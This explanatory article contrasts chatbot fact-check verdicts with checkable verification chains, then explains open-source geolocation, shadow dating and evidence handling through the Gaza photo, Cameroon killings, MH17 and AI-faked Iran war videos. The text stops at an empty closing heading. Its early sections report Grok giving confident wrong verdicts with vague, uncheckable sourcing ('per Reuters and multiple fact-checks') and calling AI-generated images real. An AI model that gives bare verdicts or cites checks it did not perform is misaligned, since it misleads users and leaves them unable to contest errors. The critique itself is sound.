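# Checkable verification chains and bare verdicts in AI fact-checking

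## What is the difference between a verification chain and a bare verdict?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the answer with reasons. It grew out of journalism and became a separate practice over roughly the past twenty years. Many people now ask AI chatbots to check claims. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, replies publicly beneath the post that a user doubts, usually within about a minute. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

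A verification chain records the steps from a claim to a conclusion, with the evidence for each, so that another person can repeat them. A bare verdict is an answer such as "real", "fake" or "false", without evidence that lets the reader check it. Many answers fall between the two. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

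### One photograph, two answers

On 26 July 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP) photographed Palestinians struggling for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. One of his pictures, of a girl pleading for food, ran on front pages around the world, and X users asked Grok about it.

*Fact check* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW, quotes one reply that dated the photograph to 10 August 2014 and placed it near Sinjar mountain in Iraq. The reply said the girl was a Yazidi, a member of a religious minority, fleeing the Islamic State group on a truck. Dirga (2025) collected further replies for the Australian agency AAP in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. One gave the date as 11 August and credited the picture to Rodi Said of Reuters. Another cited "Reuters and multiple fact-checks". None of these replies pointed to a particular Reuters picture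 that a reader could compare with the one from Gaza. Users on X and Facebook still spread the answer as proof that the photograph was misinformation.

Fact-checkers worked through the same question in steps. Greece Fact Check's *This Photo Was Taken in Gaza in 2025, Not Iraq in 2014* (2025) starts with a search on TinEye, a search engine that finds copies of a picture online. The earliest copies dated from 26 July 2025. DW's journalists ran a similar search on Google, which led them to AP. There they found a set of 11 photographs from the kitchen, another picture of the girl from a different angle, and metadata (the stored record of when and where a picture was taken). A caption in Hana's AP gallery, *Photos of Gaza's worsening food crisis*, gives the same setting and date. Dirga also checked Grok's attribution. Said had photographed Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age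 and features, but Dirga found no picture that matched.

The fact-checkers were right and Grok was wrong, but even if the reverse were true, their answers would still differ in how readers could check them. Anyone who doubts the fact-checkers can rerun their search, and a single copy of the photograph from before July 2025 would disprove their conclusion. Someone who doubts Grok's reply can only ask again or investigate from scratch. Asking again did not help much. On 28 July, after users objected, Grok gave a correct answer that named Hana and Gaza City, but on 29 July it returned to "confirmed as a Yazidi girl".

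### The parts of a chain

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset for testing automated fact-checkers, shows what a verification chain contains. The project paid annotators to rebuild, in a fixed form, the checks of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined. An annotator first rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by specifying who "we" are in "we have 21 million unemployed". The annotator then writes sub-questions, about 2.6 per claim, and each answer must link to a web page that supports it. The project archives the page in case the original disappears. If nobody can find an answer, the annotator records that too. A short justification then explains how the answers lead to the conclusion, which may be that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient.

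The dataset's builders also tested whether the steps were enough to support the verdict. A new annotator, who had not seen the original fact-check, received only the claim with its questions and answers and had to reach a verdict from them. If that verdict differed from the first annotator's, other people redid the work, and if the verdicts still differed, the builders dropped the claim. A little over a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed the second round. So even people whose job was to write the steps down, with a finished fact-check in front of them, quite often wrote steps that led another annotator to a different verdict.

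AVeriTeC leaves out claims that depend on images, but its format fits the Gaza photograph well enough. The claim is that the photograph shows a Yazidi girl in 2014.

| Sub-question | Evidence | Inference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the picture first appear online? | Greece Fact Check: on TinEye, from 26 July 2025 | A news photograph from 2014 would probably have left older copies | TinEye may have missed one |
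| Who took it, where and when? | DW: AP's credit and metadata | Hana, Gaza City, 26 July 2025 | Rests on AP's records |
| Do other pictures show the same scene? | DW: a set of 11, and the girl from a second angle | The picture comes from a longer shoot at the kitchen | These are AP's pictures too |
| Does a Reuters picture from 2014 match? | Dirga: similar girls, no match | Grok's attribution fails | Depends on how much of the archive he searched |

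The conclusion is that Hana took the photograph in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. The fact-checkers left readers to work out most of the last column. Its most important entry is the reliance on AP, because none of the three checks geolocated the kitchen by matching the scene to maps and other images. Stopping there seems reasonable for a staff picture from a large agency, and a reader who distrusts AP at least knows what to investigate.

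Some published checks do state the gaps in their evidence. EBU Spotlight's *Claim of same girl seen in different Gaza videos fuels allegations* examines footage of a different girl from May 2025. An X account had claimed the footage was staged because the same child supposedly appeared in two videos. The checkers found that the girl in the earlier video had a chipped front tooth and the girl in the later one did not. They said they had also tried to compare noses but lacked a clear profile shot, and that the footage was too limited to show much about a second child. Readers can therefore see that the case for these being two different girls rests mainly on the chipped tooth.

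Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents for *Show Me the Work* and found that repeatability was the most prominent theme in how the fact-checkers explained their work to the public. One described telling readers which website to open and which page of a database to look at. Another avoided paid recognition tools because her readers could not use them. The fact-checkers also admitted that their published steps make a messy search look straightforward. A verification chain can therefore leave out the dead ends and the lucky guess that started the search, as long as the steps it includes support the conclusion.

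### Three meanings of "real"

"Is this real?" can be three questions about a photograph or video:

- Is the file unaltered, or has someone edited or fabricated it?
- Is the caption right about who, where and when?
- Did the event happen?

*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, separately lists whether an image is authentic or edited and whether it appears in the right context.

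The dispute over Hana's photograph was about the caption. Grok said the photograph was genuine but showed something else. DW's journalists observed that many users went on to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported, which is a question about whether the event happened. Grok's answer could not have settled that question even if it had been correct, because an old photograph with a false caption is poor evidence of a famine but not evidence against one.

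In the same week, posts on X showed young Egyptians throwing bottles of food into the sea in the hope that they would drift to Gaza. Some Egyptians had done this, and two broadcasters had shared video of it, but the images in the posts were AI-generated, as Poynter (2025) reported in a fact-check from PolitiFact. Hands merged into bottles, a thumb bent the wrong way, and two of the pictures carried Grok's own watermark. When a user asked Grok whether the images were AI-generated, it replied that they were not and that they showed a real event. A one-word verdict on the posts would have to cover both the real event and the fabricated images.

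Careful investigators face the same risk. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by three staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a video of an Israeli strike in Tajrish, Iran, in June 2025. Nobody disputed that the strike happened. Some analysts matched the buildings and declared the video genuine, but specialists with AI-detection tools found signs of manipulation. The case remained unresolved. Matching the buildings shows that the place exists, and perhaps that something happened there, but not that the file is unaltered.

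### Overseeing a claim and contesting it

Overseeing a factual claim means finding out whether to rely on it, which a picture editor needs to do when deciding whether to print Hana's photograph. The user whose accurate post Grok called a misattribution needs to contest that claim, which means challenging it and getting it changed.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw a related distinction between reliability and contestability in automated decisions about people, such as whom to shortlist for a job. Reliability concerns a model's overall track record, which experts establish by testing it on many cases. Contesting concerns a single decision, and the person affected bears the burden of finding the error. Huang and Grote therefore define contestability as providing enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that the decision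 be revoked.

A bare verdict supplies no such information, and it limits oversight too. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed what a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. A bare verdict omits the arguments. Chatbots have no professional credentials, their biases are hard to detect from a reply, and seeking agreement elsewhere means starting a check of one's own. That leaves the track record, which helps a reader decide whether to ask the chatbot at all but is not much use for judging a particular answer. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, a reader who knows only that has the same reason to trust every bare verdict, including the wrong ones. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* reported that Grok also wrongly located in Yemen a separate photograph that Omar al-Qattaa of the agency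 AFP took in Gaza. Knowing about that error might help a reader, but it would not show whether Grok's next answer is wrong too.

Readers can judge a verification chain by its makers' track record, as they can a bare verdict, but they can also test its individual steps. The difference became plain after 22 January 2026, when the White House posted a photograph of the Minnesota activist Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping during her arrest. Reporters ran the picture through SynthID, which looks for hidden marks that Google's AI tools leave in images. According to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the first result was that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later one was that it was authentic. Google could not explain the discrepancy, and The Intercept had to revise its headline.

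Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, used a different method for the site Lead Stories. The Secretary of Homeland Security had posted the same scene 33 minutes earlier, with Levy Armstrong's face composed. Thompson archived both posts and laid one picture over the other. The officer, the background and even the blur over the officer's face matched, but Levy Armstrong's expression differed. The overlay proves only that the two versions differ. The evidence for which came first is the posting times, and the White House did not deny the alteration when asked. Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest, which doubters can compare with the pictures. None of this evidence depends on SynthID, so the finding still held when SynthID's result changed.

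People can contest a bare verdict, as the users who got a corrected answer from Grok on 28 July did, but they have to bring all the evidence themselves. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) names three kinds of evidence that should overturn an automated decision: equally good models that disagree about the case, wrong information about the person, and neglected facts that outweigh the rest. The paper is concerned with loans and exam-cheating accusations, but the last two kinds also apply to the photograph. The Reuters credit was wrong information, and AP's archive was the neglected fact. A chain exposes wrong information directly and makes neglected facts easier to spot, because it records where its maker looked.

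### Why an explanation is not yet a chain

An answer can include reasons and still give the reader nothing to check. Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dirga that Grok may repeat the phrases of fact-checking organisations without checking the claim correctly. "Per Reuters and multiple fact-checks" is one such phrase. A percentage can be similarly hard to check. Warren and colleagues' interviewees used detection tools that return a confidence score, and one asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean.

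*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only so far as it lets them verify the answer. In the paper's example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. If it highlights the path, a person can trace it in seconds and catch any place where it crosses a wall. If it instead describes which features of the maze influenced its answer, the description might be accurate, but the person would still have to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. Explanations of this second kind can increase over-reliance, which means accepting the program's answer when it is wrong.

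A valid path through the maze proves that it can be solved, but a faulty path does not prove that it cannot. Similarly, finding the AP original settles a good deal, but the claim that "no matching picture from 2014 exists" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Steps that rest on finding nothing therefore need the most detail about where someone looked and what they looked for.

Whether an AI system learns to give steps of this quality depends partly on what its training rewards. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so it also rewards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes. Process supervision rewards the intermediate steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends it where there is no reliable and complete measure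 of the outcome.

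## How do open-source investigators establish where and when a video was filmed?

AP's records showed where and when Hana took his photograph in Gaza. Most videos from wars and protests reach the public without such records. Someone films on a phone, the clip passes through private messages, and an anonymous account posts it to a platform that strips out the time and place stored by the phone. Open-source investigators then have to work out both from what the video shows, using maps, satellite images and other public material.

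Investigators save the file, look for the earliest copy, work out where and then when the video was filmed, compare the result with independent evidence, decide how sure they are, and publish. The nearest thing to a common standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is guidance for people who may have to defend their work in court, and it lets them return to earlier steps when they find something new.

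### Saving the file

Investigators first save the post, because it may disappear. Platforms delete violent footage under their own rules, even though it is often the best evidence of a crime. Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators who expect a post to vanish save the most reliable copy they have, even while they are still checking it. Evidence for court must include at least the web address, the page's source code and a full-page screenshot showing the date and time. It is good practice to also save the media file, its metadata and any relevant comments and account details, and to record who collected everything, when and from which computer.

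The investigator also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that a program derives from the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Anyone who has the same file gets the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it. Even years later, anyone can run the program on a copy and compare the result with the original note.

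A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the investigator saved it, but not that the video was genuine, since a fabricated video has a hash too. A different hash does not prove tampering, because platforms usually re-encode videos on upload, so two copies that look identical can have different hashes. An investigator who holds the only copy of both the file and the hash could also replace both. Publishing the hash early helps guard against this, as does asking an outside web archive to save the page, because the archive keeps its own dated copy that readers can open after the original post has gone.

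The protocol's storage rules protect this link between the file and its source. Investigators leave one evidentiary copy untouched and analyse duplicates. They keep a chain of custody, a dated record of everyone who has held the item and what they did with it. The protocol also cites IT specialists' advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one in another location. Staff should recheck the hashes of random samples to catch files that have decayed.

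Investigators also write down the question, search terms and search engine that led them to an item, and label their assumptions as assumptions. If they use an automated tool, they record its name, its version and what they entered. They do not have to log every search result, which the protocol describes as unduly burdensome. Leaving out results works less well when the finding is that no earlier copy exists.

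### Finding the earliest copy

To find earlier copies of a video, investigators take stills from several moments and run each through reverse image search engines. They record the links, the upload times with their time zones, and the engines they used, so that others can repeat the search. The video must have been filmed before the oldest copy was uploaded. That copy may also have a caption or an account name that later copies have lost.

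The protocol recommends the phrase "first copy found online" instead of "first copy online". Someone may have deleted an older post, or the video may have circulated in private groups before it became public. *Suncalc*, a guide from the investigative group Bellingcat, adds that internet blackouts can delay uploads and make the timing of events especially hard to reconstruct. An upload date therefore establishes only the latest date on which the video could have been filmed.

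### Matching the place

To geolocate a video, an investigator first needs a candidate place, which may come from a shop sign, an accent, a local person's tip or an AI model's guess. The investigator then picks out fixed features in the video, such as ridges, road junctions and rooflines, and looks for the same arrangement in satellite images. Bellingcat's *Geolocation of Infrastructure Destruction in Cameroon* (2018) uses this method on footage from the towns of Kumbo and Kumfutu, matching roofs, roads and shops. A single feature is rarely enough, because thousands of villages have a metal roof beside a dirt road. The investigator needs a combination that very few places share, such as the same roofs, trees and bend in the road in the same order from the same angle.

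Investigators record the coordinates, the camera's direction, the date of the satellite image, and the video frame beside that image with the matching features marked, so that anyone can look up the location and compare it with the video.

Checking a video's proposed location can take minutes even when finding it took months. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian military footage from just before the crash showed a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher. Many people, especially in the Russian media, took the footage as evidence against Ukraine. According to First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17*, Bellingcat needed 19 months to match the footage to a Ukrainian base camp south of Izyum, more than 150 kilometres from the crash site.

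### Working out the time from shadows

Satellite images can narrow down the date if a building or path in the video exists only in some of them. For the time of day, investigators often use shadows. The lower the sun, the longer the shadow, and the relation is exact:

tan(sun's elevation) = object height ÷ shadow length

Elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. Suppose a post 2 metres tall casts a shadow 3.46 metres long on level ground. The tangent of the elevation is the height divided by the shadow length, or 0.578, so the sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon. Only the ratio matters, so an investigator can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing the post's real height.

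The sun passes through 30 degrees twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. The standard formula for its position shows why:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

Declination is the sun's angle north or south of the equator, which depends on the date. The hour angle is 15 degrees for every hour from solar noon, and is negative before noon. Since 60 and -60 degrees have the same cosine, one elevation gives two possible times, equally far from noon.

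Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) includes an example with almost the same proportions as the post. In a still from Zabid in Yemen, from 12 May 2015, a man measures 5.67 centimetres on the screen and his shadow 9.84. Zabid's latitude is about 14.2 degrees north, and the sun's declination that day was about 18 degrees. The formula gives an hour angle of about 62.6 degrees, or 4 hours and 10 minutes on either side of solar noon. Solar noon fell at about 12:03 local time, which puts the still at about 07:53 or 16:14. The man's shadow would have pointed roughly west in the morning and roughly east in the afternoon, so an investigator who has geolocated the scene and knows which way the camera faced can tell which time is right. Bellingcat did the calculation with the website SunCalc and got 16:14.

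That precision is a little misleading, because measurements from a screen are rough. Bellingcat checked the times 15 minutes earlier and later, when the shadow would have been 1.51 and 2.02 times the man's height instead of 1.74, and concluded that the true time lay within that window. The method also requires level ground, little lens distortion, and an object and shadow roughly at right angles to the camera. In a test on a photograph from Jerusalem that met these conditions, the method gave 09:37 and the camera's clock showed 09:43. One well-chosen photograph is weak evidence of the method's usual error, though. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* (2025), from a Belgian cyber-defence laboratory, concludes that no current method gives an exact time without approximation.

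The record for this step contains the frame, the two measurements, the coordinates, the date and the resulting window of time. Anyone can measure the frame again and enter the numbers into SunCalc. If the date and time are known but the place is not, Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* draws a circle on the world map through every point where the sun stood at the right height, with a band for measurement error of up to 20%. The circle usually crosses several countries, so the tool is more useful for ruling out a suggested place than for finding one.

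### Anatomy of a Killing

In July 2018 a video spread on social media that showed soldiers leading away two women and two young children, blindfolding them and shooting them. Cameroon's government called it fake news. BBC Africa Eye, the BBC's investigative unit for Africa, worked on the video for three months with volunteers it had met on Twitter and published *Anatomy of a Killing* that September. Leroy and Strick said in *Cameroon atrocity*, the BBC's page for the film, that they could prove where and when the killings happened and who was responsible. The BBC also set out its steps in a Twitter thread, and the Spanish news site El Plural reproduced most of it.

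The first 40 seconds of the video show a mountain range with a distinctive profile. The team was searching for it on Google Earth when, as Poynter reported, a tip directed them to Zelevet, a town in the far north of Cameroon near the Nigerian border. The ridge there fit the one in the video. The team then matched tracks, buildings and trees to satellite images and placed the killings on a dirt road outside the town. Readers cannot check the tip, which came from an unnamed Cameroonian source, but the finding does not depend on it because anyone can compare the ridge in the video with the ridge on Google Earth.

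The team dated the video using satellite images and shadows. One building in the video has walls around it that were missing from a satellite image of November 2014, and the building was gone by February 2016, so the killings happened between those dates. A footpath in the video appears on satellite images only between January and April, which made early 2015 the likely time. The team then used the soldiers' shadows to calculate the height and direction of the sun. Because they already knew the location, they could use these two angles to narrow down the time of day and the date, which they put between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

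The footpath and the shadows each ruled out dates that the other evidence allowed. The shadows alone would have allowed September 2015, because the sun follows nearly the same path in mid-September as in late March, but the footpath excluded that date. The footpath and the building would have allowed January 2016, but the sun was much lower in the sky then, so the shadows excluded it.

The government had argued that its troops did not carry such guns or wear such camouflage in the region. The team identified one gun as a Zastava M21, a Serbian rifle that is rare in sub-Saharan Africa but used by parts of Cameroon's army. They also found Facebook pictures, tagged to Zelevet, of soldiers in the same dark camouflage. The government had also asked why the men wore no helmets or body armour. The BBC replied that the men were a few hundred metres from an army outpost and not on patrol.

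The gunmen's names were harder to establish, and the BBC was not equally sure of all three. Someone in the video introduces one gunman as "Tchotcho", a nickname that a Facebook profile linked to Cyriaque Bityala, a soldier on the government's list of men under investigation. Another goes by "Cobra", but his colleagues shout "Tsanga" as they tell him to stop firing, and the list included a Lance Corporal Tsanga. For the third, the BBC had only a military source, who named him as Barnabas "Gonorso". The BBC said it could not confirm this but pointed out that the list, published 11 days later, included a Barnabas Donossou. Because the list came out later, the source could not simply have copied the name from it.

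The BBC's wording shows how confident it was in each finding. It was certain of the place, called early 2015 "probable" before adding the evidence from shadows, and said it had not confirmed one of the names. A reader can also grade the findings by asking what evidence supports each one and whether the sources are independent. The BBC's working record was less orderly than its published one. The series producer, Daniel Adamson, said in *How to get started with open-source investigations* that the team mostly worked in WhatsApp groups, Slack channels and closed Twitter groups, and stayed focused by asking where, when and who. This record would probably not satisfy the Berkeley Protocol, which came out two years later, but a reader can still check the place and date without seeing the messages.

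The film cannot have caused the arrests of the seven soldiers, because the government had announced them in August, before it came out. A Pentagon spokesperson had said in July that the US military could not confirm the video's authenticity, and told The Intercept (2018) after the film that nothing had changed. In September 2020 a military court sentenced four soldiers to ten years in prison. A fifth got two years for filming and sharing the killings, as BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children* reported, and the court acquitted two others. Stopblablacam's *Zeleved summary execution* (2020) lists the three men convicted of murder as Cyriaque Bityala, Jean Baptiste Tchanga Chiengang and Barnabas Donossou Gorvo, which matches the BBC's three names apart from spelling.

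The convictions are consistent with the BBC's chain, but they do not prove that the BBC was right. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court held the trial behind closed doors and released none of its reasoning. Even a lawyer with access to the case file did not know which evidence the judges had considered. The court in effect gave a bare verdict, so nobody outside can tell whether the judges tested the BBC's chain, relied on it or ignored it.

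### What a Dutch court made of the MH17 evidence

The trial over flight MH17, whose crash killed all 298 people on board, was much more open. According to UNIAN, Bellingcat had used online photographs and videos to trace the Buk launcher to a Russian air defence brigade in Kursk, and the Joint Investigation Team (JIT), a group of police and prosecutors from five countries, later verified those findings independently. On 17 November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three of the four accused. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) sets out how the judges weighed the evidence.

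For example, investigators used two sets of photographs of a smoke trail to locate the launch site. The first photographer testified that he took his from his balcony in Torez at 16:25. Forensic scientists found no tampering with his camera or memory card, and the Dutch weather institute verified the time. The second set came from the internet, and nobody had identified the photographer. Those pictures had an upload date of 17 July and a file modification time of 16:22, and the landscape in them showed that they were taken from a block of flats in Snizhne. Each set gives only a direction, but on a map the two directions cross slightly west of the village of Pervomaiskyi.

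The judges then looked at other evidence for that launch site. Satellite images from 16 July and from 20 and 21 July showed that a dark patch had appeared in a field, with tracks more than three metres wide leading into it. A former separatist fighter, whom the court called M58, said he had seen the missile launch from that field. In intercepted calls from the morning of the launch, separatists discussed sending a Buk to "Pervomaiske", and phone-mast data matched the route. Photographs and videos showed a Buk along the same route, mostly on the same white-cabbed Volvo truck. A video from Makiivka showed four missiles on the launcher, and a video from Luhansk early the next morning showed that one was missing.

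Some of the accused had suggested, outside court, that the images and recordings were fake. The court had ordered extra expert examinations of a video from Snizhne and a photograph from Donetsk, which found no manipulation. It also found it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much varied evidence so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. This argument is strong because a forger would have had to produce phone data, satellite images and videos that all matched. The variety also makes the case an imperfect test of open-source evidence alone. The judges called each type strong evidence in itself, but they never had to decide whether the online images would have been enough without the intercepts and the missile fragments from the wreckage.

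Repeatability mattered just as much when the court rejected evidence. The defence argued for a different launch site, near Zaroshchenske, and relied on calculations by Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The judges did not consider the company independent, but they would still have given its calculations weight if others could have checked and reproduced them. Experts from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Belgian Royal Military Academy agreed that the methods were not transparent, so the court gave the findings no weight. A report from an American agency did not change this, because it repeated Almaz-Antey's conclusions without further argument or investigation.

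The JIT had also looked for evidence against its own account. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service describes inquiries into an explosion on board, an attack by a fighter jet, another type of missile, and a Buk launch from elsewhere or by Ukrainian forces. Corroboration is worth more after a search like this, since investigators who look only for support will usually find some. The judges also said the file did not reveal who had ordered the launch, or why. The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) records the court's July 2025 ruling that Russia was responsible for the downing.

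### Publishing the steps, and what stays private

Bellingcat and the BBC's investigators have no police powers and cannot compel testimony, so they rely on steps that doubters can test. Publishing the coordinates, frames and measurements also lets people with local knowledge find mistakes and professionals redo the work, as the JIT did. Adamson argued that media organisations need rigorous methods to verify videos and should explain those methods to their audiences.

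Safety is the clearest reason to withhold information. The BBC did not name its military source, who could have faced reprisals for identifying a fellow soldier. The Berkeley Protocol advises investigators to separate operational details, which may have to stay confidential to protect sources and methods, from the material they must disclose in legal proceedings. Readers have to trust any step that rests on an anonymous source, so it helps if the investigator says which step that is, as the BBC did with "Gonorso".

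Privacy matters most when investigators name people. The protocol urges special caution in identifying anyone from their features and warns that untrained analysts can get it wrong. Naming the wrong person is more serious than getting a location wrong because it can put someone innocent in danger, and investigators have done it before. Publication can also harm the people it names while a court is still deciding their case. In May 2022, before the judgment, the MH17 prosecutors put an interactive presentation of their evidence online without the defence's detailed objections. The court found that this violated the principles of due process. *The MH17-judgment* (van Oosten and Moerdijk, 2023) explains that the judges tested such complaints against the right to a fair trial. They concluded that the trial had remained fair.

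Investigators may pay for satellite images that are sharper than the free ones, under a licence that bars them from sharing the originals. They can often publish a cropped picture with the date and the supplier's name, but a reader who wants to examine the whole image has to buy it. Commercial software with secret code is harder still to check. Free tools can disappear. The BBC team used Facebook's Graph Search to look for the soldiers, and Facebook shut down most of it in 2019. Readers can still compare the ridge at Zelevet with the video, but they cannot repeat that search.

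People can check a step even if it isn't released publicly. M58's identity remained secret, but Pulatov's lawyers questioned him for several days before an investigating judge, with some restrictions to protect him. The judges compared his account with public and non-public information about the fighting. They found him unreliable on exact times and distances but accepted what he said about seeing the launch.

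## When does a checkable chain still reach the wrong conclusion?

In June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, the BBC's verification team checked a video from Tehran using much the same procedure that had worked at Zelevet. The team identified the location correctly but approved the clip, which was probably fabricated. Experts agree on the location of another video, from the Tajrish area of the city, but still disagree about the video itself.

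### The Evin Prison video

On 23 June Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) cites Human Rights Watch's finding that the strikes took place between 11:17 and 12:18 Tehran time. At 12:05 an account on X posted a grainy, six-second black-and-white clip, apparently from a security camera, in which the prison's entrance blows up. Iranian media ran the clip, and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared it.

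About three and a half hours after the post on X, BBC Verify said on its live page that it had authenticated the footage, and pointed out that the sign over the entrance named the prison. About four hours later, it said it had done its "normal geolocation and recency checks" but now suspected that the video was AI-generated. DW's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025) reports that the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD also used the clip and then deleted it. *Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare*, by Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon of the New York Times, acknowledges the paper's mistake and credits the forensic company GetReal with flagging the video first.

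The BBC was right that the gate was Evin's and that Israel had bombed it that day. A search for older copies of the clip would have found none, because someone had only just made it. The BBC's mistake was to infer from this that a camera had recorded the explosion.

GetReal found a 2023 photograph of the entrance that matched the clip's first frame, as Taouk and Hair (2025) reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC. DW's fact-checkers compared the two pictures and saw the same missing tiles beside the gate and the same bare shrubs. Photographs of the real damage show trees and bushes in leaf, as expected in June. Hany Farid, GetReal's co-founder, said the file's quality was too poor for his company's detection models, but he thought someone had probably given the old photograph to an image-to-video generator, a program that animates a still picture. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling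 falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* reports that experts also considered the sign above the door incorrect, the same detail BBC Verify had singled out.

The side-by-side comparison is more persuasive than an expert's impression of how a door wobbles because any reader can repeat it. But nobody has produced the original file. Amnesty International's *Iran*, an investigation of the strike, could trace the clip only as far as Persian-language Telegram channels. The finding that the clip was fabricated is therefore well supported but not proven.

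BBC Verify's first post gave readers little to check apart from the sign, so its published steps did not expose the error. Outsiders found the error by examining the public clip and an old public photograph. The correction was more informative because it named the two checks, so readers could see that neither tests whether someone fabricated the file.

Fittarelli and colleagues found that the clip went up one minute before the earliest authentic-looking video of the aftermath, while the strikes were reportedly still under way. They took this as a sign of preparation. They also linked the account to a network of more than 50 fake profiles, which they judged was most likely run by an Israeli government agency or a contractor. Anyone can check the timestamps, but the judgement about who ran the network depends on how well the researchers ruled out other explanations.

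The strike was real, but the clip misrepresented it. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) point out in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that the clip showed a clean, precise blast at a gate. Iranian authorities said the attack killed at least 80 people.

### The Borhan Street video

On 15 June Israel struck Tajrish, in northern Tehran. The disputed video shows one explosion in a building and another that throws cars into the air at a crowded junction. Alimardani and Gregory say that state media circulated the video on the day of the strike. However, The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) dates the video's broadcast on state television to 3 July, and BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) also describes the video as newly released in early July.

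BBC Persian compared the video with pictures of the damage from the same day and later pictures of the repairs, and concluded that it was genuine. Iran International reported that the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh agreed. WITNESS staff wrote for the Reuters Institute that the specialists WITNESS consulted saw blurring around parts of the frame, a possible trace of in-painting (using AI to replace part of a picture). The specialists also thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. According to Alimardani and Gregory, BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery, a weaker claim than BBC Persian's.

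The two sides dispute whether a match with the aftermath authenticates the footage of the explosion. If the video first appeared on 3 July, a forger would have had 18 days to study pictures of the damage. The evidence of forgery is not strong either, because the clip is a recording of a CCTV screen, and most detection tools do badly on low-quality files. So much of the scene fits other pictures that complete invention seems unlikely, but someone could have retouched a genuine recording. The camera's original file, or a second camera's view of the same seconds, would best settle the question.

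BBC Persian also published a video highlighting the details it had checked, so doubters can examine the comparison themselves. They can also see that pictures taken after an explosion cannot confirm how motorcycles moved during it.

### What a matching location shows

Investigators have often treated a matching location as a sign that a video is genuine, though it isn't proof. They used to have good reason to, because the easiest way to fake a strike on Evin was to reuse old footage. Geolocation would expose footage from another city, and a search for earlier copies might find old footage from Evin.

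A clip made with an image-to-video generator passes both checks. The generator starts from a photograph of the right place, so the clip shows the real building's tiles and proportions, and no earlier copy of the video exists. The Evin clip was also in black and white, which DW says makes it harder to find the source photograph by reverse image search. In-painting can be even harder to detect, because it can change something else in the frame without altering any landmark.

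The value of a match depends on how often fakes match too. If, for illustration, 95% of genuine videos and 5% of fakes match their claimed location, a match is 19 times as likely for a genuine video as for a fake. If generators raise the share of matching fakes to 80%, that ratio falls to about 1.2. Geolocation can therefore remain just as accurate but provide almost no evidence about whether a video is genuine.

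In late 2025, WITNESS staff wrote that video models still struggled to recreate real places accurately enough to pass a rigorous check, though they expected this to change. A forger can avoid that difficulty by starting from a photograph, but the generator then copies the season and shadows along with the building. The Evin clip showed bare shrubs, which were wrong for June, so checking when the scene could have been filmed exposed a problem that checking the location could not.

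The material that investigators compare videos with can also be false. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* describes a satellite image, shared by the state-linked newspaper Tehran Times during the 2026 war, that appeared to show heavy damage to the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. BBC Verify identified it as a fabrication, apparently based on a genuine satellite photograph. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs, which supplies genuine satellite images, extended its delay on pictures of the region from four days to two weeks.

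### The arithmetic of steps and sources

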